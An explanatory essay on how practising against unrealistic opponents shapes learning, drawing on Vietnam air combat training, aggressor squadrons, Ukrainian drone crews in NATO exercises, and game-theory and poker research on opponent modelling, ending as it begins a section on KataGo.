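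The two services also relied on different missiles. The AIM-7 Sparrow followed a radar beam from the fighter, and the AIM-9 Sidewinder homed in on heat. The Air Force used the Sparrow for 30 of its 48 kills, although about two-thirds of the Sparrows that crews fired malfunctioned. The Navy used the Sidewinder for 23 of its 24 kills, and the Navy's latest version of the missile scored 23 kills from 50 shots. The Air Force asked for that version but couldn't fit it to its launchers. Its own new Sidewinder scored four kills in 31 attempts.

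Better missiles would have increased MiG kills more than they reduced American losses. If the Air Force had doubled its kills to 96 and still lost 24 aircraft, its kill ratio would have been 4 to 1, a third of the Navy's. Training also partly determined which missiles pilots used, because Topgun instructors told students to avoid the Sparrow.

Radar control is the most serious rival explanation. Navy ships off the coast, using the call sign Red Crown, told pilots where the MiGs were, and their controllers worked closely with Topgun graduates. The Air Force had nothing as good until 29 July 1972, when it opened Teaball, a centre in Thailand that combined radar tracks with intercepted North Vietnamese radio traffic. From then on, the Air Force shot down almost four aircraft for each one it lost. It lost six in that period, at least three of them while Teaball was out of order. Its record before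 Teaball works out at about 25 kills for 18 losses, so its kill ratio more than doubled within a year, although its training had hardly changed. Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* argues that Teaball mattered as much to the Air Force as Topgun did to the Navy.

This fits what Red Baron had found about surprise. A pilot who never sees the MiG behind him can't use what he learned in a mock dogfight, but a radio warning might save him. Navy ships were giving such warnings well before 1972, and the Navy upgraded their radars in early 1967. Red Crown therefore probably doesn't explain all of the later improvement, though its controllers may have become much better at the job.

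Topgun also combined opponents that flew like MiGs with instructors who had fought real ones, a lot of flying, and lessons on which missile to fire and when. The war is good evidence that this combination helped, but nobody ran the same course with F-4s as the opponents, so we don't know how much the MiG-like aircraft contributed.

### The missile trials

The Sparrow's poor results came as a shock because it had done so well in tests. Angevine reports kill rates of 80 to 90 per cent in development trials, and its predicted hit rate from later operational tests was 71 per cent. In combat between 1965 and 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows for about 27 kills, a success rate of just over 8 per cent. The Sidewinder's predicted hit rate from tests was 65 per cent, but about 15 per cent of shots with its early version were kills.

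Almost all the test targets were drones flying at high altitude without manoeuvring, and many carried equipment that made them easier to see on radar. Technicians stored and handled the test missiles with unusual care. When one failed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test and did not count the failure against the design. Crews over North Vietnam were shooting at small fighters turning hard near the ground, and their missiles might already have been carried on dozens of flights.

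Ault's team worked out where the Sparrow's success rate fell by comparing new missiles in production tests, practice shots by Navy squadrons in the United States, and shots in combat. A shot succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The team's combat figure is higher than 8 per cent because it drew on a different set of firings.

| Step that has to work | Production tests | Squadron practice | Combat |
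|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system and missile guidance | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Missile motor | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Most of the loss occurred before combat. Guidance and control fell from 0.72 in the production tests to 0.37 in ordinary squadron practice, and hardly fell further in combat. The crews, by contrast, made few mistakes in practice, when they knew what was coming, and many in combat.

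If combat crews had performed as well as they did in practice, the overall success rate would have risen from 13 to about 18 per cent. If the equipment had worked as well as it did in production tests, and crews had made the same number of mistakes, the rate would have been about 39 per cent. A drone that dodged would have exposed the crews' mistakes, but testers would have needed missiles that had spent weeks at sea to find the larger problem, unreliable equipment. Naval Air Systems Command likewise concluded that poor reliability and maintenance mattered more than design faults, although it also blamed a design meant for use against large bombers flying straight.

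The report suggests that pilots needed accurate feedback on their shots as well as a better opponent. The Navy had already increased its dogfight practice during the war, but the report judged that much of it "has been wasted". A missile can hit only from certain distances and angles, which shrink and shift when the target turns. When experienced pilots fought mock battles over a range that tracked them with instruments, they took about half of their simulated shots from positions where the missile could not have hit. Without the instruments, they might have thought they had won. The report asked for a tracking range on each coast, as well as the school.

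The Air Force repeated the error in 1972. In tightly controlled tests, its new Sidewinder was more manoeuvrable than the old one and could hit from a wider range of positions, but in combat it scored four kills in 31 attempts.

### Aggressors, Red Flag and real MiGs

The Air Force formed its first aggressor squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in October 1972, too late to affect the war. The squadron first flew the T-38, a small training jet that the Air Force already owned and that was about as hard to spot as a MiG (Tirpak, 2017, *USAF's Aggressors*). A few years later it switched to the F-5E, whose performance was close to the MiG-21's. By 1976 there were four such squadrons, including one in Britain and one in the Philippines that travelled to front-line units. The pilots wore Soviet-style name badges and hung Russian posters in their ready rooms. They also copied Soviet tactics,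 including close direction from ground controllers, which probably mattered more.

Red Flag, which began in 1975, put the aggressors into a much larger mock war over the Nevada desert. Its designers had read research showing that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions, and they wanted pilots to fly those ten in an exercise. Watts (2008) explains the reasoning in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence*. Fighter pilots have no time to weigh their options, so they recognise a situation and do the first thing that seems likely to work. Training exposes them to situations they may later need to recognise in combat.

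The ten-mission finding is weaker support for this than it seems. Pilots who survive ten missions have learned from them, but they may also have been better from the start. If so, part of the improvement came from losing weaker pilots, and no exercise could reproduce that part.

Later wars are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. Tirpak writes that no US Air Force aircraft has lost a dogfight since the aggressors began, and that many pilots found the 1991 Gulf War less demanding than Red Flag. But by 1991 the Air Force also had the F-15, which it had designed for air combat after Vietnam. No second service flew F-15s without the training, so the effect of the training can't be separated from that of the aircraft. The F-15's early days provide better evidence. Its pilots lost mock fights to the much cheaper F-5E, and some in Congress wondered whether to buy F-5Es instead. The pilots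 started to win once they had practised against the aggressors, which shows that practice helps at least against aggressors.

The Air Force also had a secret squadron that flew real MiGs. Between 1977 and 1988, in a programme called Constant Peg, it flew MiG-17s, MiG-21s and MiG-23s from a remote airfield in Nevada. A review of *Red Eagles* (Davies, 2008), a history based on interviews with about 40 of the people involved, gives totals of 15,264 sorties and 5,930 crews, or about 2.6 sorties per crew.

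Visiting pilots first noticed how small the MiGs were. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Constant Peg* (2007), veterans of the squadron recall that the engines didn't smoke, so visitors had to search the sky one small patch at a time. The training also aimed to get pilots past the shock of meeting a real MiG while they were still in Nevada. Pilots then learned how to fight each type. A pilot who tried to out-turn a MiG-17 would overshoot it, so visitors learned to climb and dive instead, using the American jet's stronger engines. A MiG-23 would make one fast pass and leave, and was easy to beat if it tried to turn.

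Training against real MiGs was also unrealistic in some ways. The MiGs could stay up for only about 20 minutes, and never flew at night or in bad weather. Their American pilots had no manuals and little formal training on them. The accident rate was about 100 per 100,000 flying hours, far above the Air Force's normal rate, and two pilots died. The aircraft were so few and so expensive to run that the squadron planned each fight very cautiously. A visiting pilot fought a real MiG for a few minutes on a clear day, with an unusually good American pilot flying it. F-5Es were less authentic, but the Air Force could fly them far more often, and what it had learned from its first MiG-21 shaped how the F-5E pilots flew.

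The cost of keeping the MiGs flying and the easing of the Cold War ended the programme in March 1988.

### Who can play the enemy for a stealth fighter?

Pilots of the F-22 and F-35 have the opposite problem from the F-4 crews of the 1960s. Their aircraft are so hard to detect and have such good sensors that few available opponents resemble the enemy they expect. When Zumwalt studied their training in 2015, that enemy was an older type of fighter without stealth, such as the Russian Su-27.

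F-22 squadrons often used their own aircraft as the enemy. In close fights, the pilot playing the enemy limited the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of flight, but the F-22 still turned and accelerated faster than a Su-27. At long range, the F-22 was so good an opponent that trainees who used the right tactics still "died" and learned to be too cautious.

The T-38, by then more than 50 years old, caused the opposite fault by making trainees too aggressive. It had no radar and could not simulate firing a missile in flight, so trainees were not punished for their mistakes. One F-22 pilot had never lost a training fight before he reached the Weapons School, the Air Force's course for expert instructors. There he flew against F-15s and F-16s using the tactics that had worked against T-38s, and was "killed" on several missions.

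Squadron instructors tried to correct these habits in the classroom, but lectures could not easily undo what pilots had experienced repeatedly in the air. Zumwalt's evidence for these claims is a handful of interviews with unnamed pilots, and no F-22 had fought an enemy fighter, so the claims had not been tested in combat. Still, the pilots' complaints are specific, and one would expect opponents that are too strong and too weak to produce these two bad habits.

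F-15s and F-16s were the most realistic opponents because they showed up on the F-22's instruments much as a Su-27 would, and could lock on to it and shoot back. They were hard to get because their squadrons had their own training to do and the Air Force was retiring them to make room for the F-35. The T-38 was also much cheaper to fly. In 2013 an hour's flying cost about $62,000 in an F-22, $39,000 in an F-15C, $23,000 in an F-16C and $9,000 in a T-38. One training squadron could produce only eight new F-22 pilots a year when it used its own aircraft as opponents, but produced 31 with help from T-38s and older fighters.

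Simulators were cheaper but had faults of their own. At F-22 bases, the simulators' computer-controlled enemies could not detect the F-22 beyond a certain distance but always had its exact position within it. Pilots could easily learn to stay outside a cutoff that didn't exist in the real world. A better simulator in Georgia modelled enemy radars in detail and had stations for 12 human opponents. The two F-22 squadrons in Alaska had a combined nine days there in 2014.

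The Air Force has since tried to fill the gap with contractors. In September 2022 Top Aces announced a five-year contract to fly former Israeli F-16s against trainee F-22 and F-35 pilots, and by 2023 it had four of the jets at each of two bases. The War Zone's *Top Aces' Viper The "Most Maneuverable F-16 I Have Ever Flown"* describes an upgraded version with a modern radar and a helmet sight for aiming missiles well to the side of the nose, a threat that the F-22 could not imitate in Zumwalt's day. Only one of the four jets at the Florida base had the upgrade at the time. The company's pilots say they can exploit mistakes that a T-38 could not, which agrees with Zumwalt, though they are selling the service.

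Meanwhile, the expected enemy has changed. China now flies stealth fighters, which an F-16 imitates poorly. The Air Force therefore revived the 65th Aggressor Squadron, which had lost its F-15s to budget cuts, and gave it F-35s. Gandara explains in *From spectator to aerial gladiator*, an Air Force article from about 2023, that the squadron uses mission-planning software to make the jet imitate a chosen enemy aircraft. An opponent that was too capable in 2015 may now be about right if the software settings are accurate. The squadron chooses those settings with help from intelligence agencies, whereas the Constant Peg pilots could learn what a MiG-21 did by flying one.

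Foreign observers watch Red Flag closely, so F-22 and F-35 pilots have to hide some of what their aircraft can do during the live exercise. Tirpak reported in 2017 that the Air Force planned to move more of the exercise into simulators for this reason. Pilots can use their aircraft's full capabilities in a simulator, but their opponents are only as realistic as the software or the people controlling them.

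## What happened when Ukrainian drone crews played the enemy?

Ukrainian drone crews have spent years fighting the Russian army, while American pilots in aggressor squadrons have to learn the enemy's habits second hand. In 2025 and 2026, Ukrainian crews joined the opposing side in three large exercises in Estonia, Sweden and Germany. Each time, a small number of Ukrainians "destroyed" a surprisingly large number of armoured vehicles. The exercises leave little doubt that the vehicles were easy to find from the air. It is less clear how many a real enemy would have destroyed, or how much the losing side learned.

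### Estonia and Sweden

The Hedgehog 2025 exercise, held in Estonia in May 2025, involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that about ten Ukrainian drone operators destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out some 30 other strikes in under half a day, within an area of less than 10 square kilometres. NATO troops never reached the operators. A participant quoted in UNITED24 Media's *NATO drills reveal drone warfare could eliminate two battalions* recalled the NATO battle group "just walking around, not using any kind of disguise".

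The drone crews also became known for eliminating "two battalions in a day". An armoured battalion has dozens of vehicles, so 17 vehicles would not account for two battalions. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises* makes the weaker, more believable claim that the battalions had effectively lost their ability to fight within the terms of the exercise.

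Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal of the Estonian Defence Forces said the aim was to subject the troops to friction, stress and "cognitive overload as soon as possible". Planners degraded the troops' communications and flooded them with information while the drones hunted them. Russia would try to do much the same, but these added difficulties mean that the ten drone operators weren't solely responsible for the damage. Writers have drawn different lessons from that half-day. In War Room, a writer with a background in logistics blames NATO's supply system. Others concluded that the tank is obsolete, which Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* rejects.

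A year later, at the Aurora 26 exercise in Sweden, 15 Ukrainians played part of the enemy force on the island of Gotland. Two of their pilots describe it in The Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*. The team took part in an attack on an airfield, a defence against an armoured assault and a special forces mission. Only six Ukrainians were in the field at a time, split between a reconnaissance team and a strike team. The strike team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, usually straight into the target.

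At the airfield, the defenders tried to jam the drones' radio signals. The Ukrainians had brought some drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so can't be jammed, but never needed them. In the armoured assault, the Ukrainians spotted the Leopard 2 tanks and CV90 infantry vehicles long before these reached the front line. Swedish media reported that the Ukrainians destroyed 28 of 32 advancing vehicles in one scenario, according to Digi24's *5 lucruri de știut după exercițiul militar*, a Romanian summary of a Kyiv Post article.

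Digi24 reports that the pilots and technicians came from a former ceremonial brigade and a newly formed infantry brigade. These were not Ukraine's most famous drone units. Although the crews had come more or less straight from the front, their success suggests that an enemy would not need its best crews to do this sort of damage.

### Combined Resolve 26-07

The fullest accounts concern Combined Resolve 26-07, an exercise held in spring 2026 at the training centre in Hohenfels, Germany. Greywolf, the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the American 1st Cavalry Division, faced the centre's resident opposing force. Crews from Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone regiment that had also sent operators to Hedgehog, reinforced the opposing force. The main battle lasted about ten days on a range of 14 by 27 kilometres.

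The Wall Street Journal reported the brigade's defeat in August. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* retells the story, reporting that some 3,500 Americans tried to seize a defended position and that dust revealed their vehicles' positions. In October the brigade's commander, Colonel Michael Ziegelhofer, and six of his officers published their own version in *Military Review*, a US Army journal. Volný's *Nemesis proti Greywolf*, a Czech summary of the officers' article, reports more than 750 drone contacts. Ukrainians may not have flown all of these drones, since U.S. Army's *Eerie Company* describes a new company in the resident opposing force that was flying its own FPV drones.

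The officers' most quoted figures are that drones caused about 70 per cent of the brigade's casualties over the first three days, and that this share had dropped below 30 per cent by the end of the third day. Both figures could be true if, for example, the brigade lost equal numbers each day and drones caused about 90 per cent of losses on each of the first two days and 30 per cent on the third. El Español's *Operadores ucranianos de drones asombran al US Army en un ejercicio* (2026) places the drop in "the following days". A drop that late might partly reflect the Ukrainians' departure, because they changed sides in the second half of the exercise, but on day three they were still fighting the brigade.

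The share of casualties can also fall without casualties themselves falling. Volný writes that the losses themselves fell below 30 per cent, which is a different claim. The invented numbers below show two ways the share could drop by the same amount.

| | Lost to drones | Lost to other causes | Total | Drone share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early day | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| Later day, if the brigade hides better | 12 | 30 | 42 | 29% |
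| Later day, if other weapons do more damage | 70 | 170 | 240 | 29% |

In the last row, drones destroy as much as before, but the brigade is much worse off. We would need the daily totals to tell which row is closer to what happened at Hohenfels.

The count is harder to interpret because the opposing force used drones to find targets for its artillery as well as to attack directly. Suppose a drone spotted a tank and a shell then destroyed it. If the officers counted that as a drone casualty, a drop in the share means the brigade was getting better at avoiding both direct drone attacks and shelling guided by drones. If they counted it as an artillery casualty, some crews may have escaped the drones but been shelled instead.

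### What the brigade changed

Novosti's *ŠAMAR ZA AMERIČKU ARMIJU! Ukrajinska posada dronova demolirala elitnu oklopnu jedinicu*, a Serbian account of the same article, quotes the officers as saying that the drop came from changes in how Greywolf fought, not from the enemy easing off. The brigade's jammers could protect an area up to two kilometres across, but they worked only from fixed positions. Crews had to move them forward in stages, which left vehicles exposed whenever the brigade advanced. The jammers also did little against drones controlled through fibre-optic cables.

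More than half of the formation therefore had to rely on older methods. Soldiers camouflaged their vehicles and spread them out, took minor routes, and practised leaving a position before shells could land on it. The officers estimate that such fieldcraft and drills made up about 60 per cent of the brigade's fight against drones. That number is a judgement, since nobody tested the jammers and the camouflage separately, but the reasoning is sound, because a tank crew on the move had no jammer to protect it and could only try not to be seen. The officers say the soldiers had already trained in these skills but began to use them properly only after the heavy losses of the first days.

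Hiding made it harder for commanders to track and communicate with their units. The brigade's crews switched off Blue Force Tracker, the system that shows commanders where their own units are, because its transmissions could give them away. They also used their radios less and disconnected their Starshield satellite links. At the National Training Center, the opposing force has to jam a brigade to slow its decisions, but at Hohenfels the brigade cut some of its own communications. Supplies took twice as long as planned to arrive because the enemy was hunting the supply routes. Even if a brigade loses fewer tanks to drones, it still has to refuel on time and know where its companies are.

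When Greywolf switched to the attack, it had more than 700 drones of its own and the help of an experimental drone battalion. At first its headquarters couldn't cope with them. The software for planning reconnaissance was built for a handful of sensors, reports arrived faster than staff could read them, and nobody had a complete count of the drones in the air. So the brigade stopped directing drones one by one. Commanders gave the drone units a list of priority targets, with the enemy's drone control stations near the top, and let them hunt for those targets on their own. At the end of the exercise, the brigade broke through dense forest in two places about six kilometres apart, and the opposing force stopped neither attack.

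The brigade had gotten better at handling its drones, but this is poor evidence that it had learned to beat Nemesis, because by then the Nemesis crews were helping the Americans.

### A company commander's objections

Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of Greywolf's companies, thought the newspaper story of a "drubbing" left out too much. He gives his version in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*.

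Watson's first complaint is that Greywolf lacked the counter-drone equipment he wanted, because the Army has been giving its newest technology to selected units and Greywolf was not one of them. If he is right, the result shows what Nemesis could do to an ordinary armoured brigade in 2026, and may not apply to one with better defences. The result is still useful, because an army at war also has to send brigades that lack the newest equipment.

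The layout of the range also helped the Ukrainians. Watson's company had to drive into the Hohenfels training area through its only gate, and the reconnaissance drones were already above it. Armies at war also have to use bridges and mountain passes that the enemy can watch, but their commanders can sometimes choose another route, cross at night or shell the likely observers first.

Watson also insists that drones did not win alone, because the enemy still needed scouts and infiltrators on the ground to exploit what the drones had seen. His company drove its Bradleys, tracked infantry vehicles, into steep wooded gullies that armoured units normally avoid, sometimes across 40-degree slopes. He argues that the armour made this possible, and that the skies cleared of drones once his soldiers began to hunt the operators.

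Watson's timeline is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's. In the press accounts, Ukrainian drones wrecked an American attack. In Watson's account, his company spent its first days preparing a defence, attacked on the sixth day, and had the Ukrainians alongside it for the second half of the exercise. Different companies may have had different missions, so both versions could be partly right. Watson was defending his own soldiers' record and saw the battle from one company. But the newspaper also relied on a few individuals, and Ziegelhofer and his officers were in effect assessing their own work.

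### Simulated kills and revived vehicles

The exercise at Hohenfels simulated drone strikes without explosions. Fakty's *Дроны против бронетехники* (2026), another summary of the newspaper's report, explains that a drone only had to hover over a vehicle or come within a set distance of it for an observer to record a kill. A real FPV drone may hit a branch, fail to explode or damage a tank without stopping it. A weapon's success rate can fall far between a controlled trial and a war, as the Sparrow missile's did over Vietnam.

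Other rules worked against the drone crews or had mixed effects. At Aurora, the Ukrainians flew only replica FPV drones loaded with sandbags. Soldiers on the other side had blank ammunition, so even well-aimed machine-gun fire could not bring a drone down. One tank crew on Gotland fired at a drone anyway, which its pilot found very funny.

At Hohenfels, the drones eliminated vehicles so quickly that the organisers sent the vehicles back in as fresh units to keep the exercise going. Hedgehog's commanders likewise revived the dead and wounded. This is normal in training, for the reasons General Pace gave after Millennium Challenge, but it means the same tank can be destroyed several times, so a count of kills may exceed the number of vehicles that an enemy could have destroyed. Reviving units also hides how the battle would have ended. An armoured brigade that had lost most of its vehicles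 by the third day of a war could not have broken through the forest a week later.

Revival probably affects learning even more than it affects the score. A crew that drove down a dusty road on the first day and "died" there came back knowing not to do it again. In a war, some of those soldiers would be dead. Much of the improvement at Hohenfels therefore happened in a way that no brigade could repeat in combat, which is a good reason to train there first.

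### How well do Ukrainians represent Russians?

The pilots on Gotland accepted that they were playing Russians but refused to wear the red tape that Russian soldiers use to identify themselves. In some respects they were well suited to the role. *How Russia Fights*, a 170-page US Army study summarised in Task & Purpose's *'Brutality over precision'*, describes a Russian routine in which one drone finds a target, artillery or an FPV team attacks it, and another drone checks the damage. Ukrainian crews have had to survive this routine, and they work in a similar way themselves.

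The six pilots on Gotland and the ten in Estonia could not reproduce the scale of Russian drone use and electronic warfare. According to the study, which covers the war up to June 2024, Russia uses tens of thousands of drones a month. Russian battalions also have their own electronic warfare systems, which can jam radios and satellite navigation and locate anyone who transmits. The pilots' opponents therefore had much less to deal with than a NATO brigade facing a Russian offensive would.

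The Ukrainians' skill may have had the opposite effect on the result. Watson's soldiers heard that one Nemesis member had close to 500 battlefield kills, and the study found that the quality of Russian units varied widely. The Ukrainians also used their own methods and, in Estonia, their own battlefield software, Delta. In skill, they were therefore closer to a worst case than to the average Russian drone team, though they represented only a small fraction of Russian firepower. Learning to hide a tank from them is useful preparation for facing Russia, but the number of tanks they destroyed is a much less reliable guide to what Russia would do.

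### What the exercises show about learning

None of the three exercises had a comparison group. No similar brigade went through Combined Resolve against the ordinary opposing force with the same equipment, so nobody knows how quickly Greywolf would have improved without the Ukrainians. Its soldiers were also getting to know the ground and repeating the scenario, which tends to improve performance against any enemy. And if heavy early losses made them take camouflage seriously, any opponent good enough to inflict those losses might have had the same effect.

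Experience elsewhere gives some reason to think so. DefenseScoop's *Army's heavy units face counter-drone capability gaps* (2026) reports that another armoured brigade struggled with drones at the National Training Center, whose resident opposing force is American. One commander there said that without a rapid answer to enemy drones, "we're not going to be successful at continuing to maneuver". But the center is in the Mojave, which has little forest to hide in, and the two brigades didn't fight the same battle, so the comparison is only rough.

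The Ukrainians may have added more as teachers than as opponents. On Gotland, the losing side stopped to work out why it had lost so many vehicles, tried again, and afterwards asked the Ukrainians to point out its mistakes. Their many suggestions included better camouflage than a net and longer-range antennas, which would let drone pilots work further from danger. At Hohenfels, the same crews that had hunted the Americans later showed them how to fly cheap drones over long distances. As with Topgun, we can't separate the value of fighting these people from the value of talking to them.

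Digi24 cites Ukrainian press reports that NATO's tactics had not changed at all between Hedgehog and the exercises of 2026. However, different units took part each time. If a Swedish regiment repeats a British battle group's mistakes, the lesson hasn't spread to the Swedes, but the British may still have learned it.

The US Army gave Ukrainians a different role at its next big exercise at Hohenfels, Saber Junction, in August and September 2026. ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026) reports that about a dozen of them advised the visiting American brigade. Around half of that brigade's engagements began with drone contact. The experimental drone battalion that had supported Greywolf also came to present what it had learned from the Ukrainians. According to DroneXL (2026), this was the battalion's last task as an experimental drone unit. The Army had set it up in January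 with about 600 soldiers to learn from Ukraine's drone war, and in August ordered it to become ordinary airborne infantry again.

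## How does practice against the wrong opponent teach the wrong strategy?

At Hohenfels, Greywolf's soldiers took camouflage seriously only after heavy losses to drones. Hiding takes time and slows a column down, so a unit that seldom meets drones in training has little reason to do it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on an opponent, gives an upper limit on the harm this kind of practice can do. Researchers have also measured the harm in poker and Go programs, over far more games than any army could play.

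### A limit on the loss

Suppose a trainee meets several kinds of opponent in proportions q, the practice mix, but real opponents come in different proportions, p. The trainee picks the strategy with the best average result against q and then has to use it against p. The loss is how much worse this strategy does against p than the strategy that does best against p.

The loss is at most 2 × R × d. R is the range of possible results, from worst to best, and d is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the share of encounters you would have to change to turn one mix into the other. If drones appear in 10% of practice runs and 70% of real ones, d is 0.6.

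In the proof, V(s, q) is the average result of strategy s against mix q. Strategy a is the best against the practice mix, and strategy b is the best against the real one.

1. For any single strategy s, V(s, p) and V(s, q) differ by at most R × d. Only a share d of the encounters differ between the mixes, and changing one encounter changes its result by at most R.
2. The loss is V(b, p) − V(a, p). This equals [V(b, p) − V(b, q)] + [V(b, q) − V(a, q)] + [V(a, q) − V(a, p)], because the extra terms cancel.
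3. The middle bracket is never above zero, since a is the best strategy against q. By step 1, each of the other brackets is at most R × d, so the loss is at most 2 × R × d.

The trainee can overrate the chosen strategy and underrate a better one, by at most R × d each. If the practice mix is nearly right, both errors are small. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove a result close to step 1 and conclude that a player who fully trusts a slightly wrong model of the opponent will do only slightly worse than expected.

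### An invented example: road or forest?

In this invented example, a brigade can move by road or through forest. The table shows how often it gets through.

| Route | No enemy drones | Enemy drones | Practice: drones in 10% of runs | Real war: drones in 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 90% | 20% | 83% | 41% |
| Forest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The brigade learns during practice to take the road, and in the war it gets through 41% of the time when it could have managed 60%, a loss of 19 percentage points. The formula gives only an upper bound on the loss, which here is 84 points (2 × 70 × 0.6).

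The two routes are equally good when drones appear in 3/7 of cases, or about 43%. If the planners raise the share of practice runs with drones from 10% to 40%, the exercise is much closer to the real war, but the brigade gains nothing because the road still looks slightly better (62% to 60%). Raising the share from 40% to 45% changes the brigade's choice and removes the whole loss. Extra accuracy beyond that makes no difference to this decision, and the brigade would choose the right route even if every practice run had drones.

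An exercise can also have too many drones. If the real enemy had drones in only 30% of cases, a brigade that took the road would succeed 69% of the time, and one that had learned to stay in the forest would succeed nine percentage points less often. The F-22 trainees made errors in both directions, depending on which aircraft played the enemy.

Fidelity therefore matters most where an error would change a decision. If intelligence officers estimate that the enemy will have drones in 50% to 90% of cases, that is enough to choose the forest. They would need a more precise estimate if the range were 30% to 60%.

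The example doesn't account for people getting better at whatever they practise. A brigade that always trains on the road may see its success rate in the forest fall to 50% by the time it needs to go there.

### When the opponent reacts

The limit of 2 × R × d assumes that the real mix stays the same whichever strategy the trainee picks, and this assumption fails if the enemy reacts. Suppose drones appear in 10% of practice runs because that is how often the enemy has used them so far. The practice and real mixes match, so d is zero and the limit on the loss is also zero. But when the brigade takes the road, the enemy sees the column and sends drones, and the brigade's chance of getting through falls to 20%. The forest would have given it a 60% chance, so the loss is 40 percentage points.

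If the enemy chooses after seeing the route, the brigade should compare the worst case for each route, which is 20% for the road and 60% for the forest. The forest is the better choice no matter how rarely the enemy has used drones in the past.

An opponent may even encourage the wrong strategy. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts very conservatively, waits for the other player to take advantage of this, and then turns aggressive. A model of this player built from the early hands would fit those hands but fail to predict the aggressive play that follows.

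Game theorists measure this danger by a strategy's exploitability in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game is the best average result a player can guarantee, and a strategy that guarantees it is an equilibrium strategy. Exploitability is how far a strategy's average result falls below that value when the opponent knows the strategy and makes the best reply. In the example, the value is 60%, and exploitability is zero for the forest and 40 points for the road. Taking the road gains 23 points over the forest against the practice enemy but can lose 40 against an enemy who reacts.

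### Poker programs tuned to one opponent

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this kind of trade-off in two-player limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with hidden cards and fixed bet sizes. They took seven existing poker programs and typically recorded 5 million hands of each playing against a very simple program that called and raised at random. They built a model of each program by counting what it did in each situation, and calculated a best response, the strategy that wins most against the model. The full game is too large for this calculation, so they used a simplified version that treats similar hands as the same, then played the resulting strategies in the full game.

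Each best response played all seven programs and CFR5, a strategy close to equilibrium. Scores are in thousandths of a bet per hand, so a player who folds every hand loses 750.

Every best response beat the program it was built for, often by a lot, but the best responses lost 42 of their 49 match-ups against other opponents. The program A60 was so weak that its own best response won 2,170 from it, yet it beat all six strategies built for other programs. A60's best response lost 142 on average across all eight opponents, even with its win over A60 included.

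The same method produced two of the seven programs, S1239 and S1399, which differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 beat S1239 by 75, while the best response to S1239 beat it by 106. Johanson and colleagues take this as a sign that best responses are fragile even when the model of the opponent is only slightly wrong. It also fits Ganzfried and Sun's result, since a small change in the opponent reduced the winnings without turning them into a loss.

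Johanson and colleagues then proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. They solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with a set probability and can otherwise do anything. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) adds that the unrestricted part of this opponent plays rationally and knows what the player believes. The probability determines how far the player trusts the model. At 1, the result is the best response to the model, and at 0 it is an equilibrium strategy. At any setting, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable can win more against the model.

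By the same method, the invented brigade should take the road only if it is more than about 63% sure that the enemy will behave as the practice opponent did, rather than send drones every time.

For the poker tests, the researchers set the dial so that each compromise had an exploitability of about 100.

| | Best response | Compromise | CFR5 (near equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings from A60, when built for A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
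| Winnings from A80, when built for A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| Winnings from PsOpti4, when built for PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| Match-ups lost against other opponents | 42 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 0 of 7 |
| Worst result against other opponents | −701 | −45 | 17 |

(CFR5 was not built for any opponent, so its last two rows cover all seven programs.)

The compromises gave up much of the profit from the weakest programs but avoided almost all of the risk. Their advantage over CFR5 was mainly against the opponent they were designed for. Averaged over all eight opponents, three of the seven compromises won less than CFR5.

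In another test, the researchers came closer to the situation of an army preparing for an enemy it has never fought. They built two adaptive players that could switch between four strategies during a match. One had four best responses and the other had four compromises. Each played 1,000-hand matches against the four programs it was designed to face and two programs from other developers. Against the unfamiliar programs, the player with the best responses did poorly, while the player with the compromises won more than CFR5. Preparing for particular opponents helped against new ones, as long as the preparation did not rely on every detail of the old ones.

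The same group reported a weakness in the compromise two years later. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, built models of a slightly too aggressive program called Orange. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, trusting the model more made the strategy both easier to exploit and worse at beating Orange. A million games of Orange against a program that never folded and otherwise acted at random produced a useful model, but a million games of Orange against itself did not. Some situations never arose when Orange played itself, so the model's predictions for them were guesses. An intelligence officer who watches a foreign army's exercises against its own troops may have a similar gap. Johanson and Bowling's remedy was to set the trust separately for each situation, according to how much they had seen of it.

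*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that uses a model to propose a strategy, calculates how much the best possible opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that figure is above a set limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but can't raise its expected loss above the limit. Against one opponent, a strategy that relied only partly on the model kept 46% of the best response's extra winnings with only 6% of its exploitability. The check works because the games were small enough for a computer to search completely. No military exercise is that small, so a commander has to estimate the worst case by having people look for it.

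### KataGo's blind spot

The poker strategies were tuned to weak or slightly flawed opponents, but the Go program KataGo is evidence that a very strong practice opponent doesn't solve the problem. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo became much stronger than any human by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its practice opponent was superhuman, but it evaluated every position the same way KataGo did.

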